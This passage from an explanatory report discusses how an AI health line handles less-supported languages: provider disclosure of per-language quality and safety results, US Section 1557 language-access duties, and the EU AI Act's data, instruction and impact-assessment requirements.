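Providers could save deployers much of this work. Mukherjee and colleagues want them to publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, with quality and safety results for each language. They also want providers to state when a model should refuse because its ability in a language is inadequate. The authority could then see that C was not on the list, and whether B's score had fallen since the last version.

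Peppin and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, similarly propose that governments encourage providers to report which languages each model family covers and how well it performs in them. They also propose examining which languages published safety research includes. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it could benefit from such comparisons, but that does not make the proposal worse.

It is hard to define which languages a model "supports". Mistral, for example, claimed only a handful of languages, although people used its models in many more. It is probably more useful to know how much deliberate work went into a language and what the tests showed.

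A published list could also encourage providers to claim fewer languages. Peppin and colleagues argue that governments could test a model in the languages its provider claims, so a provider could avoid tests by claiming fewer. Requiring an entry for every language with more than a set number of users, even if the entry is only "untested", would reduce this incentive. The requirement would not help a language with very few users, and providers may not know how many people use each language.

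Results by language also require tests, which many languages lack. Peppin and colleagues therefore ask governments to support openly available tests, pay for long-term work by speakers of endangered languages, and give researchers more access to computing. Their own experience shows why volunteers are not enough. In Cohere's Aya project, which collected training data in many languages, 35 volunteers began working on Burmese, but contributions suddenly stopped when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

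Safety tests also need local knowledge. For another part of the project, paid native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts and marked whether each harm was recognisable worldwide or specific to their own culture. A translated test would probably miss many of the culture-specific harms. In human evaluations, a separate round of safety training cut harmful answers to such adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%, so safety work can be effective in the languages that receive it.

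Even a complete set of published results would not be enough to decide whether a model is fit for the health line, because a provider cannot know whether local phones display C, whether B speakers find the answers clear, or whether the interpreter picks up the phone.

### What US health law requires

In 2024, about 28.5 million people aged five and over in the United States had limited English proficiency, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The main rule on language access in health care implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the rule covers organisations that receive federal money, the federal health department (HHS) and bodies set up under part of the act.

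If A is English and the authority receives federal money, the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires it to take "reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" for each person with limited English it is likely to serve, whether they speak B or C. The help must be free, accurate and timely. The section lists no languages and sets no minimum number of speakers, so the authority cannot exclude speakers of C merely because its software doesn't support their language.

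When someone needs an interpreter, the authority must offer a qualified one. It cannot require people to bring their own or rely on a child, except temporarily in an emergency while it looks for an interpreter. A menu option that connects C speakers to a qualified interpreter fits these duties far better than a model that replies in the wrong language.

A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex, technical or non-literal. Instructions for a medicine would normally meet at least one of these conditions. The translator has to review each translation that is sent, so the authority could not check 300 sample translations and then send thousands of others without review.

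The review requirement applies less clearly to a chatbot. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes the department's description of machine translation as text-based automated translation between languages. A model that receives a question in B and answers directly in B has no original text to translate, so the requirement may not apply to it, even though the risk to the patient is the same. The general duties of accuracy and meaningful access would still apply.

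The section also sets no accuracy score and does not require an organisation to test a model in each language or publish the results. People could disagree about what counts as "reasonable steps" for a language with very few interpreters. When the department judges compliance, it must give substantial weight to how important the programme and the particular communication are to the person, so a missing interpreter matters more in a conversation about surgery than in one about parking.

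The access rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider Section 1557 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain.

A related protection has become weaker. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for policies that unintentionally harm one group more than others under its rules for Title VI, an older civil rights law that covers national origin. A C speaker who relied on Title VI would now have to show that the authority discriminated intentionally, although unequal results could still be part of the evidence. HHS argues that the old rules went beyond the law and pushed organisations towards decisions based on race. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, had condemned a similar change by the Justice Department because it removed a way for people with limited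 English to challenge policies that look neutral. Leaving a language out of a chatbot is usually such a policy, because it can happen without any intent to harm C speakers. The HHS announcement mentions no change to the Section 1557 access rule, which makes that rule more important to C speakers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, systems that help public bodies decide who is eligible for health care, and some medical devices. A line that only gives general health information may fall outside this group, in which case these provisions would not require its operator to test it in B or C.

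Article 10 of the act requires a high-risk system's training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system. That list does not include language, but test data with nothing in B seems unlikely to suit a region where a quarter of patients speak B.

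Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. This could require separate results for B, although the act does not say so explicitly. The instructions must be easy for the health authority to understand, but this does not oblige anyone to translate the service for patients.

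The provider defines the system's intended purpose, which limits how far these duties extend to unsupported languages. A provider that sells an emergency triage system for languages A, B and C needs suitable data for all three. If its instructions limit the system to A and B, the data requirements give it little reason to consider C. The authority deploying the system must follow those instructions, so it should not use the system for speakers of C, but Articles 10 and 13 do not require it to offer them an alternative.

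Article 27 may mean that C has to be considered after all. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body has to assess which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. A proper assessment of the triage system would have to include patients who speak C.

The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027 or later, so an authority has to check which date now applies to its system.
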